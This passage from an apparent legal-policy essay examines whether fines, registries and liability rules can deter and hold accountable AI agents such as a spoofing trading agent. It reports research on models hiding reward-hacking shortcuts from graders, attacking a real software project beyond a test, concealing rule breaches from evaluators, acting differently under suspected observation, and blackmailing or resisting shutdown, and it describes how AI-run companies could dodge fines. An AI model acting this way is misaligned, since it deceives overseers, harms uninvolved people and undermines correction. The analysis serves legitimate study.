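Fining an A-corp deters it only if the AI systems in charge lose something they need. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib rely on what they call the resource constraint thesis, that an agent needs resources, above all computing power, to achieve any goal.

They expect scarcity to make AI managers careful about whom they trust. Suppose a Claude instance trying to book a flight to Istanbul controls an A-corp, and another instance trying to book a flight to Copenhagen asks to join. The manager might let the newcomer compare taxi prices but not buy plane tickets. A careless manager would lose the A-corp's money to systems with other goals, and the A-corp would run out of computing power and disappear. The surviving A-corps would be those whose managers all wanted roughly the same thing. They would behave like single agents with stable goals and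 avoid breaking the law because fines would use up resources they needed.

This plausibly explains how A-corps would protect themselves from theft and waste. Human companies guard their bank accounts too, and many that fail to do so go bankrupt. But it is less convincing as a reason for A-corps to obey the law.

An agent needs computing power, but a fine may not reduce its supply. The A-corp's human owners can top up its account after a fine or empty it after a good year. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib acknowledge in a footnote that owners might take all the money if the AI's goals differed from theirs. They reply that the owners of a successful A-corp might sensibly pay its AI managers a salary by letting them spend some of the money on their own goals. A bank has no obvious reason to do this for a trading agent that works just as well without pay. An agent whose computing power depends on satisfying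 the bank has a reason to do so, and the bank may tolerate some profitable spoofing.

Competition also rewards profit, however a company makes it. In the trading example, a manipulator whose sanction was too small would still earn more than its honest rival and soon outgrow it. Competition among A-corps would therefore spread lawful habits only where regulators were already good at catching offenders and fined them enough.

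Many A-corps would also probably run on the same few models. If copies of a model shared goals across company boundaries, A-corps that looked like competitors would, like the twins, be happy if any one of them succeeded. The registry would list them as separate companies, but a fine on one would do little to deter the group.

### Returning under a new name

Other scholars have proposed giving each AI agent a unique identifier without making it a company. Krook objects that if the law punishes an agent with one identifier, its user can create another agent with a new one. The new agent would have no memory of the punishment. Krook considers a possible remedy, a checkpoint at the entrance to each online platform where an agent would have to identify its owner and read about the punishments that earlier agents had received. Identifying the owner would be useful, but reading about past punishments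 might not be, since an agent that learned how seldom the platform punished anyone might decide to take the risk.

Krook accepts that A-corps would help, because a court could bankrupt a whole group of agents at once, but thinks they leave enough gaps that the law must still hold users liable directly. One of those gaps is the danger that Hoel and Aguirre see in machine-run companies, which could copy themselves and move their assets to the copies before a court seized them. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply to a related worry, that AI systems would create a new A-corp for every instance. They point out that each A-corp would cost money to register and fund, and that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But an evader would need only one spare A-corp, ready to take over on the day of the fine. They also say they will answer the objection that criminals could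 switch identities, but their chapter on objections doesn't address it.

Some measures would make evasion much harder. American courts can already reverse transfers that debtors make to keep money from their creditors. A registry of owners would show which A-corps belonged together, and it could refuse a new A-corp to anyone whose last one had been shut down for fraud. But these measures all work through the human owner, so they need thin identity, and thick identity would add little to them.

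None of this stops a user who never registers, who might hide behind a shell company or run an openly available model that requires no account. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect unregistered agents to have trouble buying computing power, because sellers would prefer customers they can sue. That would seriously hinder an agent that needs a data centre, but not a trading agent as simple as Byrd's, which could run on an ordinary computer.

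When an owner is unknown, a court can still act against property, as it does when it arrests a ship. In 1941 the US government brought a case against 135 packages of Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness. Alexander, Simon and Pinard explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) that such cases don't make the goods legal persons. A court could seize a server or freeze an account on the same basis, without first deciding what an AI agent is.

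### Creating a person or recognising one

Alexander and colleagues think the law should keep treating today's AI systems as objects. (Two of them, Alexander and Simon, also wrote the proposal for suspending AI systems that have rights.) For some advanced future systems, they compare corporate personhood with legal identity. Legal identity is official recognition as a natural person, usually through birth registration, and it brings rights that a government can't withdraw at will, such as freedom from slavery.

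An A-corp would have corporate personhood. Alexander and colleagues see this as an advantage because a legislature can decide what belongs to a company without settling what an AI system is. That question is hard because a single instance may use servers in several countries, and when a developer updates a model, it may be unclear whether the old system has learned something or a new one has replaced it.

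Their main objection is that a company is never the same thing as the AI system it is supposed to represent. If a court dissolves Grandpa's art supply business, Grandpa himself is still there. Similarly, a court could dissolve an A-corp and leave its AI managers free to run another. Alexander and colleagues accept that this might not matter if the purpose were only to give victims somebody to sue, but it matters a great deal if the purpose is to stop a particular AI system.

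They tentatively prefer giving some future systems a legal identity, and each system might receive an "existence certificate" in place of a birth certificate. Their reasons come mostly from outside criminal law, such as the confusion if people wanted to marry robots or leave them money. But the certificate would also allow a court to sanction the AI system itself.

Officials would then have to know what they were certifying. Suppose an AI person copies itself and one copy commits a crime. If the copies share a certificate, the innocent one is punished too, but if each has its own, they can pursue a common plan while risking only one of themselves. Alexander and colleagues take encouragement from the 1951 Refugee Convention, whose drafters disagreed profoundly about what makes someone a refugee but still agreed on a usable definition. That precedent is helpful for deciding which AI systems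 qualify as persons, but less helpful for counting them, because officials assessing refugees already know that each applicant is one person.

Legal identity would also rule out some sanctions. A registrar could strike off an A-corp that broke the law, whereas a person's legal identity normally lasts until death. The A-corp is therefore the more practical proposal for penalising AI systems. Legal identity would make sense only for a system that should have rights for other reasons.

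### What a registry would need to show

Regulators could test a registry before relying on it. They could have registered agents commit planted breaches on a simulated exchange, then ask investigators who don't know which agents were responsible to name each one and its owner. The proportion of agents they named correctly would be an estimate of q. Some of the agents should use stolen keys, share a model with their rivals or work through short-lived copies, because a test with only cooperative agents would be a poor measure of how well investigators can identify agents that are hard to trace.

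The results for owners and agents should be separate, because a registry that nearly always led to the right owner would be valuable even if no one could use it to tell one instance from another. Victims would still know whom to sue.

Besides accurate records, the case for A-corps needs a trial showing that fining an A-corp changes what its agents do next, and that agents in other A-corps don't take over the forbidden trade. Researchers could let some owners reimburse their A-corps for fines and forbid others from doing so. If the fines changed the agents' behaviour equally in both groups, the loss of resources would probably not be the cause, which would be evidence against the resource constraint thesis.

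Researchers would also need to check whether sanctioned agents came back. A month after each sanction, they could look for active agents with the same owner, instructions and weights. If they usually found one, the registry would be recording offenders without stopping them.

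## Whether AI systems change their conduct when penalised

Even if investigators could always identify the right agent, penalising it would deter only if the penalty changed what that agent, or another one, did next. People use "punishment" for three different things. A developer can lower a model's score during training, which changes its weights. A user can write a threat into the instructions, which changes only the text that one instance is working from. A court or platform can take money, computing power or access away from an agent that continues to operate afterwards.

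| | Penalty in training | Threat in the instructions | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The weights | The context of one instance | The agent's resources and its record of past events |
| Whom it affects | Every instance that runs on the new weights | The instance that reads it | The agent and whoever owns its assets |
| When it comes | Usually before release | Before or during a task | After a breach |
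| Nearest human equivalent | Upbringing | A warning sign | A fine or a lost licence |

Legal deterrence works by making people expect a penalty. A driver who has never had a speeding fine slows down because she knows about the camera. A training penalty changes an AI system's habits directly, whether or not the system anticipates it. A threat gives the system a penalty to anticipate, but it may be a bluff. The closest match to legal deterrence is a real loss that the system knows about in advance.

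### How a training penalty works

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs and a grader scores each one. A penalty is a deduction from that score. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make outputs with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely.

If the grader catches breaches at random, the same calculation applies to training as in the theory of sanctions as costs. With the payoffs in Nerantzi and Sartor's example, any penalty above 38 would make manipulation score worse than lawful trading on average over thousands of practice trades. Training would therefore make manipulation rarer, even if the agent did not know that a penalty existed.

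Detection is rarely random. Suppose a model learning to write software can either solve each problem honestly or take a shortcut, such as changing the test its program is supposed to pass. The model describes most of its shortcuts openly in its written reasoning. The grader deducts 20 points for each shortcut it detects, and it detects only those the model describes.

| Output | Share of outputs | Score without penalty | Compared with average of 6 | Score with penalty | Compared with average of −2 |
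|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 50% | 2 | −4 | 2 | +4 |
| Shortcut, openly described | 40% | 10 | +4 | −10 | −8 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 10% | 10 | +4 | 10 | +12 |

The penalty makes open shortcuts rarer and honest solutions more common, as the developer wanted. But an unmentioned shortcut beats the average score by three times as much as an honest solution does. If training goes on long enough, unmentioned shortcuts will replace honest solutions, because they still score 10 and honest solutions score 2. This can happen even if the model has no intention of deceiving anyone.

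### Google's accidental experiment

In October 2026, Google described a real case in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

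If shortcuts increased in proportion to those signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who counted only suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra shortcuts, which the model may have been learning anyway because they scored well. The run was also small, and Google did not use it to make any product. Google cites the result as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

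Byrd's spoofing penalty worked better because his detector used the agent's orders rather than an explanation of them. A court that orders a firm to retrain its trading agent should therefore ask what information the firm's grader uses. If the grader penalises incriminating words, the retrained agent may still spoof but leave less evidence for the next investigation.

Training can also change conduct in cases very different from those it covers. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on examples of cheating at tasks where cheating did little harm. Its rate of successful cheating on tasks where cheating did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight also raised how often it cheated when doing so required evading oversight, from 23% to 50%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably made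 the habit spread more easily. Still, developers have a good reason to correct minor cheating before it spreads. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### Threatening a model

Many users believe that chatbots perform better when threatened, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has said that models tend to. At the Wharton School, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, giving five models 198 very difficult science questions and 100 engineering questions. Each model answered every question 25 times with no special wording, and 25 times with each of eight additions to the prompt. One addition threatened to punch the model and another to report it to HR. A third was a forwarded email warning that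 the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials. Others offered tips of a thousand or a trillion dollars.

Across more than 330,000 answers, neither threats nor tips had any meaningful overall effect on accuracy. An email threatening shutdown made two of Google's Gemini models less accurate because they sometimes replied to the email instead of answering the question. A story about a mother who needed cancer treatment raised one model's engineering score by nearly 10 percentage points but did nothing similar for the others. On individual questions, adding such text to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 36 points or lowered it by up to 35, and the researchers could not predict which questions would improve and which would get worse.

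This is only weak evidence about deterrence, because the models had no rule to break. A threat can't supply a chemistry fact that the model never learned, any more than it could for a student in an exam. The trading agent, by contrast, already knows how to trade lawfully and only has to choose to. The threats were also absurd, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. Still, the study is a good reason to doubt that models have a general fear of punishment.

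Wording can affect whether an AI agent breaks rules. Margolin's silver-trading agent helped to move the price much more often when a rival made it personally responsible for avoiding a loss. An agent that is sensitive to this kind of pressure might also break rules less often when threatened with a fine.

Telling an AI system not to cheat sometimes reduces cheating without any threat of a penalty. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of tests on Anthropic's Claude models, includes coding problems that no honest solution could pass. On these problems, an instruction not to cheat reduced Claude Mythos Preview's cheating rate from 37.5% to 20%, and the older Claude Opus 4.6's rate from 45% to 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's screen, the instruction reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with it (31.6%) than without it (24%). An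 experiment on threats therefore needs a comparison group that is given only the rule. Otherwise, researchers might credit the threat with an effect that the rule alone would have produced.

### Knowing about the harm and attacking anyway

The most detailed evidence on how a current model responds to such information comes from a security incident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. The model went beyond the exercise and tried to attack a real software project run by an uninvolved maintainer. No harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unauthorised actions in 9 of the 43 test runs.

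Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. When a task becomes too long for a model's context, the software replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers cut the record off just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

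After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But its attack rate did not fall, and even with all 16 edits it attacked in every observed run. Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they had said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have suspected that the researchers were testing it.

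Mythos 5 would fail Abbott and Sarch's test for knowing a fact, because it affirmed that the maintainer was real but did not take this into account when planning. Similarly, a trading agent might correctly describe the fine for spoofing and then trade as if there were no fine. Researchers therefore have to observe how AI agents behave to find out whether penalties deter them, because the agents' answers to questions are unreliable evidence.

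Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning that the maintainer was simulated. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a real maintainer who used such an assistant would be just as likely to have that file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that it comes from training that favours completing tasks. The same kind of reasoning could make penalties ineffective, because an agent that has convinced itself the market is simulated has no reason to worry about a fine.

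An explicit ban reduced attacks much more than facts about the victim did. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 edits, Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. A ban that fails even 3% of the time is inadequate for an agent that can hack, but attacks fell sharply without any threat to the model.

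None of these runs involved a penalty, so they don't show that penalties fail. They are stronger evidence against expecting an agent to hold back merely because it can work out that somebody would get hurt. They give some support to O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal to build agents that follow rules, although Mythos 5 did not reliably follow even a clear rule.

### What makes an agent hold back

In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each one tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider. When a model stopped, they also read its reasoning to see why.

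| Model | Tried to deliver the attack | Main stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
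| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models had the same perfect record for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected a practical difficulty, so it might have attacked if the task had been easier. An obstacle can therefore prevent an attack by a model that would ignore a moral reason. This favours confinement over deterrence, although deterrence might also work if an agent would treat a likely fine as another obstacle.

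The low rates of the newer Claude models are encouraging but hard to interpret. The possibility that the exercise was a test of conduct came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in those of the newer Claude models. These models may have improved, or they may have behaved well because they recognised that they might be under observation. GPT-6 Astra described the results it was getting back as fabricated in 89% of its runs, so its 32% rate may be a poor guide to what it would do on the real internet.

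### The chance of getting caught

If an agent behaves better when it suspects a test, it is responding to observation, which is part of what deterrence requires. But it may learn to avoid being observed rather than to stop the breach. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an example from an ordinary tutorial that was not designed to trick the model. After a tool gave an unexpected response, Google's Gemini 3 recognised in its reasoning that an explicit rule applied and that it could comply by refusing. It broke the rule anyway, concealed this from the user and reasoned about what evaluators would be able to see. This is only one case, but enforcers should worry most about agents that, like this one, understand a rule and pay attention to detection while breaking it.

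*Appendices supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking* contains a scenario in which an agent earns a point for every hotspot its sensors find and loses 100 points if a log shows that it created the hotspots itself. The agent can also delete the log entry. If the entry remains, the agent needs more than 100 false hotspots to come out ahead, but if it deletes the entry, even one raises its score. One model's response described the scenario as a test and the act as a crime with a maximum sentence of 15 years in Germany. However, Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini all cheated successfully more than half the time, without any special training, on tasks where cheating required both serious harm and evading oversight.

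Researchers have studied financial crime by AI agents since at least 2023, when Scheurer and colleagues placed GPT-4 in a simulated trading firm. The BBC, in a report that *Law at the Speed of AI* cites, said that an AI bot was capable of insider trading and lying. The researchers also varied how risky the illegal trade appeared to the agent, which is the right kind of test for deterrence. But GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models differ so much from one another that researchers would have to repeat the test on each.

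### Real losses and agents without a future

A real loss can incapacitate an agent or deter it. Losing computing power or access incapacitates the agent by limiting what it can do, regardless of how it interprets the loss. A loss deters the agent only if it influences the agent's choices. If the agent is built on a language model with fixed weights, the loss can do this only through the context, for example when the agent reads that its balance has dropped from 300 to 200 or finds a line in its notes about a fine for cancelled orders. A false report of a fine would look the same to the agent.

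If an AI agent's only records of a fine are its notes and account balance, it has no trace of the fine once the operator erases the notes and refills the account. The difference between a threat and a real loss is therefore smaller for such an agent than for a person, who feels the loss whether or not anyone mentions it. Real losses do keep the threat credible, because an agent that can check its balance will eventually notice if nobody collects the fines.

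Whether a penalty deters an AI system also depends on when it comes. An instance of a trading agent that a bank starts in the morning and shuts down in the evening will be gone long before a regulator finishes an investigation. If it pursues only that day's profit, a fine three months later would not deter it. An immediate penalty still could, for instance if the exchange froze the account as soon as it detected a false order, preventing the agent from finishing its task.

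Some models act as if they had something to protect. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recalls earlier test scenarios in which models from several companies blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. In Palisade Research's tests, models that resisted shutdown did so more often when no other copy would survive. The models may value their own continuation, in which case the threat of deletion could deter them. Or they may resist only because they can't finish their task once they are switched off. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by telling some of the agents that another copy will complete the task if they shut down. If those agents stopped resisting, their resistance would have been about the task, and they would have no reason to fear a penalty that came after the task was done.

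### Whether one agent's penalty deters another

Criminologists distinguish specific deterrence, in which a penalty discourages the person who received it, from general deterrence, in which it discourages everyone else. Most deterrence in human law is general, because courts punish few people but many others hear about the punishments. After Navinder Sarao's conviction for spoofing, other traders could read about the case and imagine themselves in his place.

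AI agents have no such common knowledge by default. Because a model's training ends before it is used, an instance started tomorrow will have no information about a fine imposed yesterday unless it looks the case up or somebody puts the news in its instructions. Even then, the news might have no more effect than the facts about the maintainer had on Mythos 5. If it did have an effect, that might be because the agent learned from it that spoofing is forbidden. An operator can tell the agent that in one sentence, without anyone penalising an AI system.

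A developer can also respond to one agent's breach by retraining the model, which changes every instance at once. No court can do this with human traders. But the other instances would then behave differently because the developer had altered them, not because they had learned from what happened to the first agent. The developer could make the same change whether or not a court had penalised that agent. A penalty might give the developer a reason to retrain the model, but it would then be deterring the company rather than the AI system.

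Two agents that share a model are so alike that what happens to one could be very informative to the other. If an agent learned that a copy of itself had tried a particular disguise and failed, it would have an excellent reason to avoid that disguise and just as good a reason to look for a different one.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could answer most of these questions in a simulated market. They would use a language model with fixed weights, so that any change in conduct came from the penalty rather than retraining. Each agent would keep its own notes and an account over many trading days, and would need the money in the account to pay for computing power. The payoffs could be those in Nerantzi and Sartor's example. The researchers would record every order in a log that the agents could not read or alter, and would count disguised spoofing separately from open spoofing.

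| Group | What the agent reads beforehand | What happens when the exchange detects spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nothing about spoofing | Nothing |
| Rule only | Spoofing is forbidden | Nothing |
| Empty threat | The rule, plus a 20% chance of a fine of 100 | Nothing |
| Announced fine | The same | The agent loses 100 |
| Surprise fine | The rule only | The agent loses 100 |

Until the exchange first detects a breach, the agents facing an empty threat and those facing an announced fine are in the same position. If the two groups behave differently after that, the actual loss affects their conduct. If the agents facing a surprise fine improve after paying it, they have learned from experience, which is specific deterrence.

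Further groups would test whether agents weigh the penalty or simply obey the rule. A 5% chance of losing 400, a 20% chance of losing 100 and a 50% chance of losing 40 all carry an expected loss of 20, so an agent that calculates in the way Nerantzi and Sartor describe should be deterred equally by all three. It should ignore a 20% chance of losing 1, because manipulation would still be worth 9.4, against 2 for lawful trading. If that token fine worked as well as the large ones, the agents would be responding to the rule, and legislators would not need to worry about the size of the penalty.

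To test general deterrence, the researchers could tell some agents that another trader had spoofed and paid a fine, and tell others that the trader had spoofed and gone unpunished. Both stories remind the agents that spoofing exists and is forbidden, so only a difference between the two groups would show that the penalty deters. Half the agents in each group should run on the same model as the trader in the story. The researchers could also tell some agents that their account would close that evening, before any fine was due. If fines deterred only the agents whose accounts stayed open, penalising short-lived instances would be pointless.

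The researchers would need about 200 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in spoofing from 20% of runs to 10%, which would be easy to run in a simulation. Keeping the agents from recognising the simulation would be harder. An agent that suspects a test may behave well under every condition, which would make all the penalties look effective. One solution would be to repeat the experiment in ordinary office work, where an agent has a real budget and could break a harmless rule, such as a limit on how many files it may open.

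## Whether victims can be compensated

A penalty that reliably deterred AI agents would still do nothing for the people an agent had already harmed. They need restitution.

### Why confinement pays nobody

Confining or deleting the trading agent gets no money to the traders who overpaid, and it may reduce their chances of getting any, because the firm may have no other income to pay them from. Deletion can also destroy evidence. The exchange has a record of the agent's orders, but a claimant may need the agent's notes, instructions and weights to show what was wrong with it. The researchers who replayed Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project needed both the record of the incident and a working copy of the model. A court would therefore do better to suspend a harmful system first. If the court later ordered deletion, an independent expert could keep a sealed copy until the last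 claim was over.

Selling the software might also raise money for victims. After arresting a ship, a court can sell it to pay the victims, and the buyer can hire a better captain. An AI agent that taught itself to manipulate markets is harder to sell because the learned behavior is part of the software. No buyer would pay much without proof that the previous owner had kept no copy.

Fines usually go to the state, so they can leave less money for victims. For example, if a firm has 5 million left, traders have lost 4 million and the regulator collects a fine of 3 million first, the traders can recover at most 2 million, half their losses.

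### How victims are paid now

A victim gets paid only if there is a defendant to sue, the defendant has assets, and a court can seize them. Nobody can sue the trading agent. Making it a legal person would change that, but a judgment against it would still be worthless if its account were empty or its money sat in a cryptocurrency wallet that only the agent could open. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh therefore argue that AI persons would need assets "capable of being seized by a court" (quoted in Brensing, 2026, *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*).

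A bank usually meets all three conditions. In 2020 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US regulator, ordered JPMorgan to pay about $920 million for years of spoofing by its human traders, including about $312 million in restitution. Few victims could have won this money alone, because each had lost only a little on trades that looked normal.

Insurers pay many victims too. Under a 2018 British law, when an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to wait while companies argue about whose software failed, and no one has to punish the car or decide whether it did anything wrong.

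### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will make some claims over software easier. Member states must write it into their own laws by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

The new directive makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product, whether it comes inside a device or over the internet. A manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it took every care. A product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect, and a court must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that its updates introduce.

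Victims often can't show what went wrong inside an AI system. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, as long as the victim shows that a defect is likely. But a company can disclose only what it still has, so an early deletion order could leave the victim with less evidence.

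The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but only for individuals, and it excludes property they use solely for work. If an AI agent wipes a family's photographs, its manufacturer may have to pay. If the trading agent makes other traders overpay for shares, the directive doesn't help them, because it does not cover purely financial losses.

Manufacturers also have a defence if they can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can withhold this defence in some circumstances. It might cover the hardest responsibility gaps. However, each published experiment like Byrd's makes the defence harder to use, because the test is what anyone could have discovered, not what the manufacturer foresaw.

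The directive also doesn't ensure that the manufacturer can afford to pay compensation. It lets member states set up compensation schemes for people whom an insolvent company can't pay, but it doesn't require them to.

The AI Liability Directive, a companion law that the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped victims with claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's proven fault had caused the system's harmful output. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, citing a lack of agreement. The trading agent's victims lost little from the withdrawal, because they would still have had to prove that somebody was at fault. It matters more to someone wrongly refused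 a loan by a carelessly designed AI system, who must now rely on their country's ordinary rules of proof.

### The Roman slave's fund

Some scholars would instead have the AI system pay from a fund that the law ties to it. Leibo and colleagues draw their proposal from ancient Rome.

Roman law treated slaves as property, so they could own nothing. But an owner could let a slave manage and do business with a fund called a *peculium*, which might consist of cash, a workshop or other slaves. The fund still legally belonged to the owner. If the slave ran up a debt, the creditor could sue the owner, but could normally recover only up to the value of the fund.

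This gave merchants a reason to deal with slaves, and it let owners profit from a business without risking the rest of their property. But an owner who had ordered the deal or appointed the slave to run a shop could owe the whole debt, and one who had taken the proceeds owed at least that amount.

Merchants still took a risk, because the owner could usually deduct whatever the slave owed him before anyone else got paid. If the fund held 1,000 and the slave owed 300 to the owner and 900 to a merchant, the merchant could recover only 700.

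Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium" similar to an escrow account, in which a third party holds the money. An AI agent would need registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might do. The digital version could improve on the Roman one if anyone could look up the balance and the owner could neither withdraw the money nor deduct old debts from it.

But the peculium is a better precedent for contracts than for accidents. A merchant who thought the fund too small could refuse to trade, but a passer-by whom the slave injured had no such choice. Roman law had a separate rule for injuries, which required the owner to pay for the harm or hand over the slave (the noxal surrender that Mulligan would revive for robots). The trading agent's victims are in the passer-by's position, because traders on an exchange don't know whose orders they are trading against. They can't insist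 on a bigger fund, so the law would have to set its size.

What victims can recover also depends on whether the fund adds to the owner's liability or caps it, as the peculium did. Suppose an agent does 10 million of damage, its fund holds 1 million, and the bank that owns the agent has plenty of money. If the bank is also liable, the fund only lets victims collect the first million sooner. If the fund caps the bank's liability, victims lose 9 million that they could have recovered without the fund.

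### One company or a hundred

A legislature that capped liability could require every AI entity to hold a minimum amount of capital. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that this might fail because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business among many of them, each with little money (abstract in Solum, 2026, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*).

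In the invented example below, an owner always invests 10 million in total, and one agent then causes 10 million of harm.

| How the owner divides the business | Capital in each entity | What the victim can recover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 entity | 10 million | 10 million |
| 20 entities | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 100 entities | 100,000 | 100,000 |

With a hundred entities, the victim recovers 1% of the loss and the owner keeps the 9.9 million in the other ninety-nine. Raising the minimum capital to 500,000 would push the owner towards twenty larger entities, but the victim would still recover only 5%. Zucca argues more generally that most of the protection from liability survives even if each entity has to contain a few units of the business.

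Long before AI, owners used separate companies to limit what victims could collect. In 1962 a New York taxi hit a pedestrian named Walkovszky. The taxi belonged to one of ten companies that a man named Carlton allegedly ran as a single business. Most of the companies had two cabs, and all carried only the minimum insurance of $10,000. The state's highest court ruled in 1966 that Walkovszky's complaint, as it stood, did not justify making Carlton pay personally. The court added that if the required insurance was too low, it was up to the legislature to raise it. Carlton's scheme required paperwork to form a new company for every couple of cabs, but software could do that paperwork in seconds.

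Zucca proposes adding up liability across all the entities that one person or company controls, so that the owner in the example pays 10 million however the business is divided. Brensing proposes that AI systems run operating companies while a holding company under human control bears the ultimate liability, which could have a similar effect. But if the holding company's liability is also limited, the victim can recover no more than that company owns. Both proposals also depend on knowing who controls each entity, so ownership registers such as the one for A-corps would help.

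### When every agent fails at once

Compulsory insurance seems to solve the problem of agents having too little capital to pay claims, because an agent with 100,000 of its own can buy cover for a claim of 10 million. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect agents and charge more for risky ones. Insurers can afford large claims because they collect premiums from many customers, few of whom have an accident in the same year.

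Zucca's second objection is that many AI entities run on the same model, so one defect can make them all cause harm at the same time. In another invented example, an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a loss of 1 million.

| | Each agent fails independently | All the agents fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per year | 10 million | 10 million |
| Typical year | About 10 claims | No claims |
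| Very bad year | About 20 claims, or 20 million | 1,000 claims, or 1 billion |

The average cost is the same in both cases, so an insurer that looked only at averages would charge the same premium. If the failures are independent, claims exceed 20 million less than once in 500 years. If they are shared, claims reach 1 billion once a century on average, and an insurer without that money goes bankrupt and leaves most of the victims unpaid.

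Regulators could make insurers hold more capital, but Zucca thinks the usual standard is wrong. EU insurers must hold enough to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. If the yearly chance of the shared failure were 0.4%, it would fall entirely within the years the rule excludes. Cutting that chance to 0.1% would prevent an average of 3 million of harm a year but would not lower the insurer's capital requirement, so the rule would not reward the improvement.

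The developer is best placed to prevent a shared failure, because only the developer can repair the model for everyone. Yet Zucca finds that under current liability rules developers bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause. He compares this to securitisation, in which a bank bundles its loans and sells them to investors. Regulators require banks to keep at least 5% of the risk so that they don't make careless loans and pass on the losses. Developers also pass on risk, but to victims, who never agreed to take it and cannot price it.

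A hypothetical example shows why 5% is too little. A model has a 10% chance of containing a defect that would do 1 billion of harm, and the companies using the model could pay only 100 million of that. A repair costing 20 million would prevent 100 million of expected harm. A developer that bore 5% of the unpaid 900 million would expect to save only 4.5 million by making the repair, so it would make the repair only if its share were just over a fifth or more. A repair costing 80 million would also be worthwhile for society, but the developer would make it only if it bore about 89% of the unpaid loss. Zucca therefore concludes that the developer should bear nearly all of that loss. If nobody can observe how much safety work the developer does, he would make the developer bear the full harm from its defects, including the part that its customers could pay.

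He would also require developers to hold capital for this purpose. The rule suits harm caused by a defect in a model better than it suits the case of the trading agent, whose spoofing came largely from the firm's instruction to maximise profit. A court would have to decide whether the harm came from the model or from how it was used. A developer that gives its model away may also have no revenue from which to build up capital.

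### Argentina's bill

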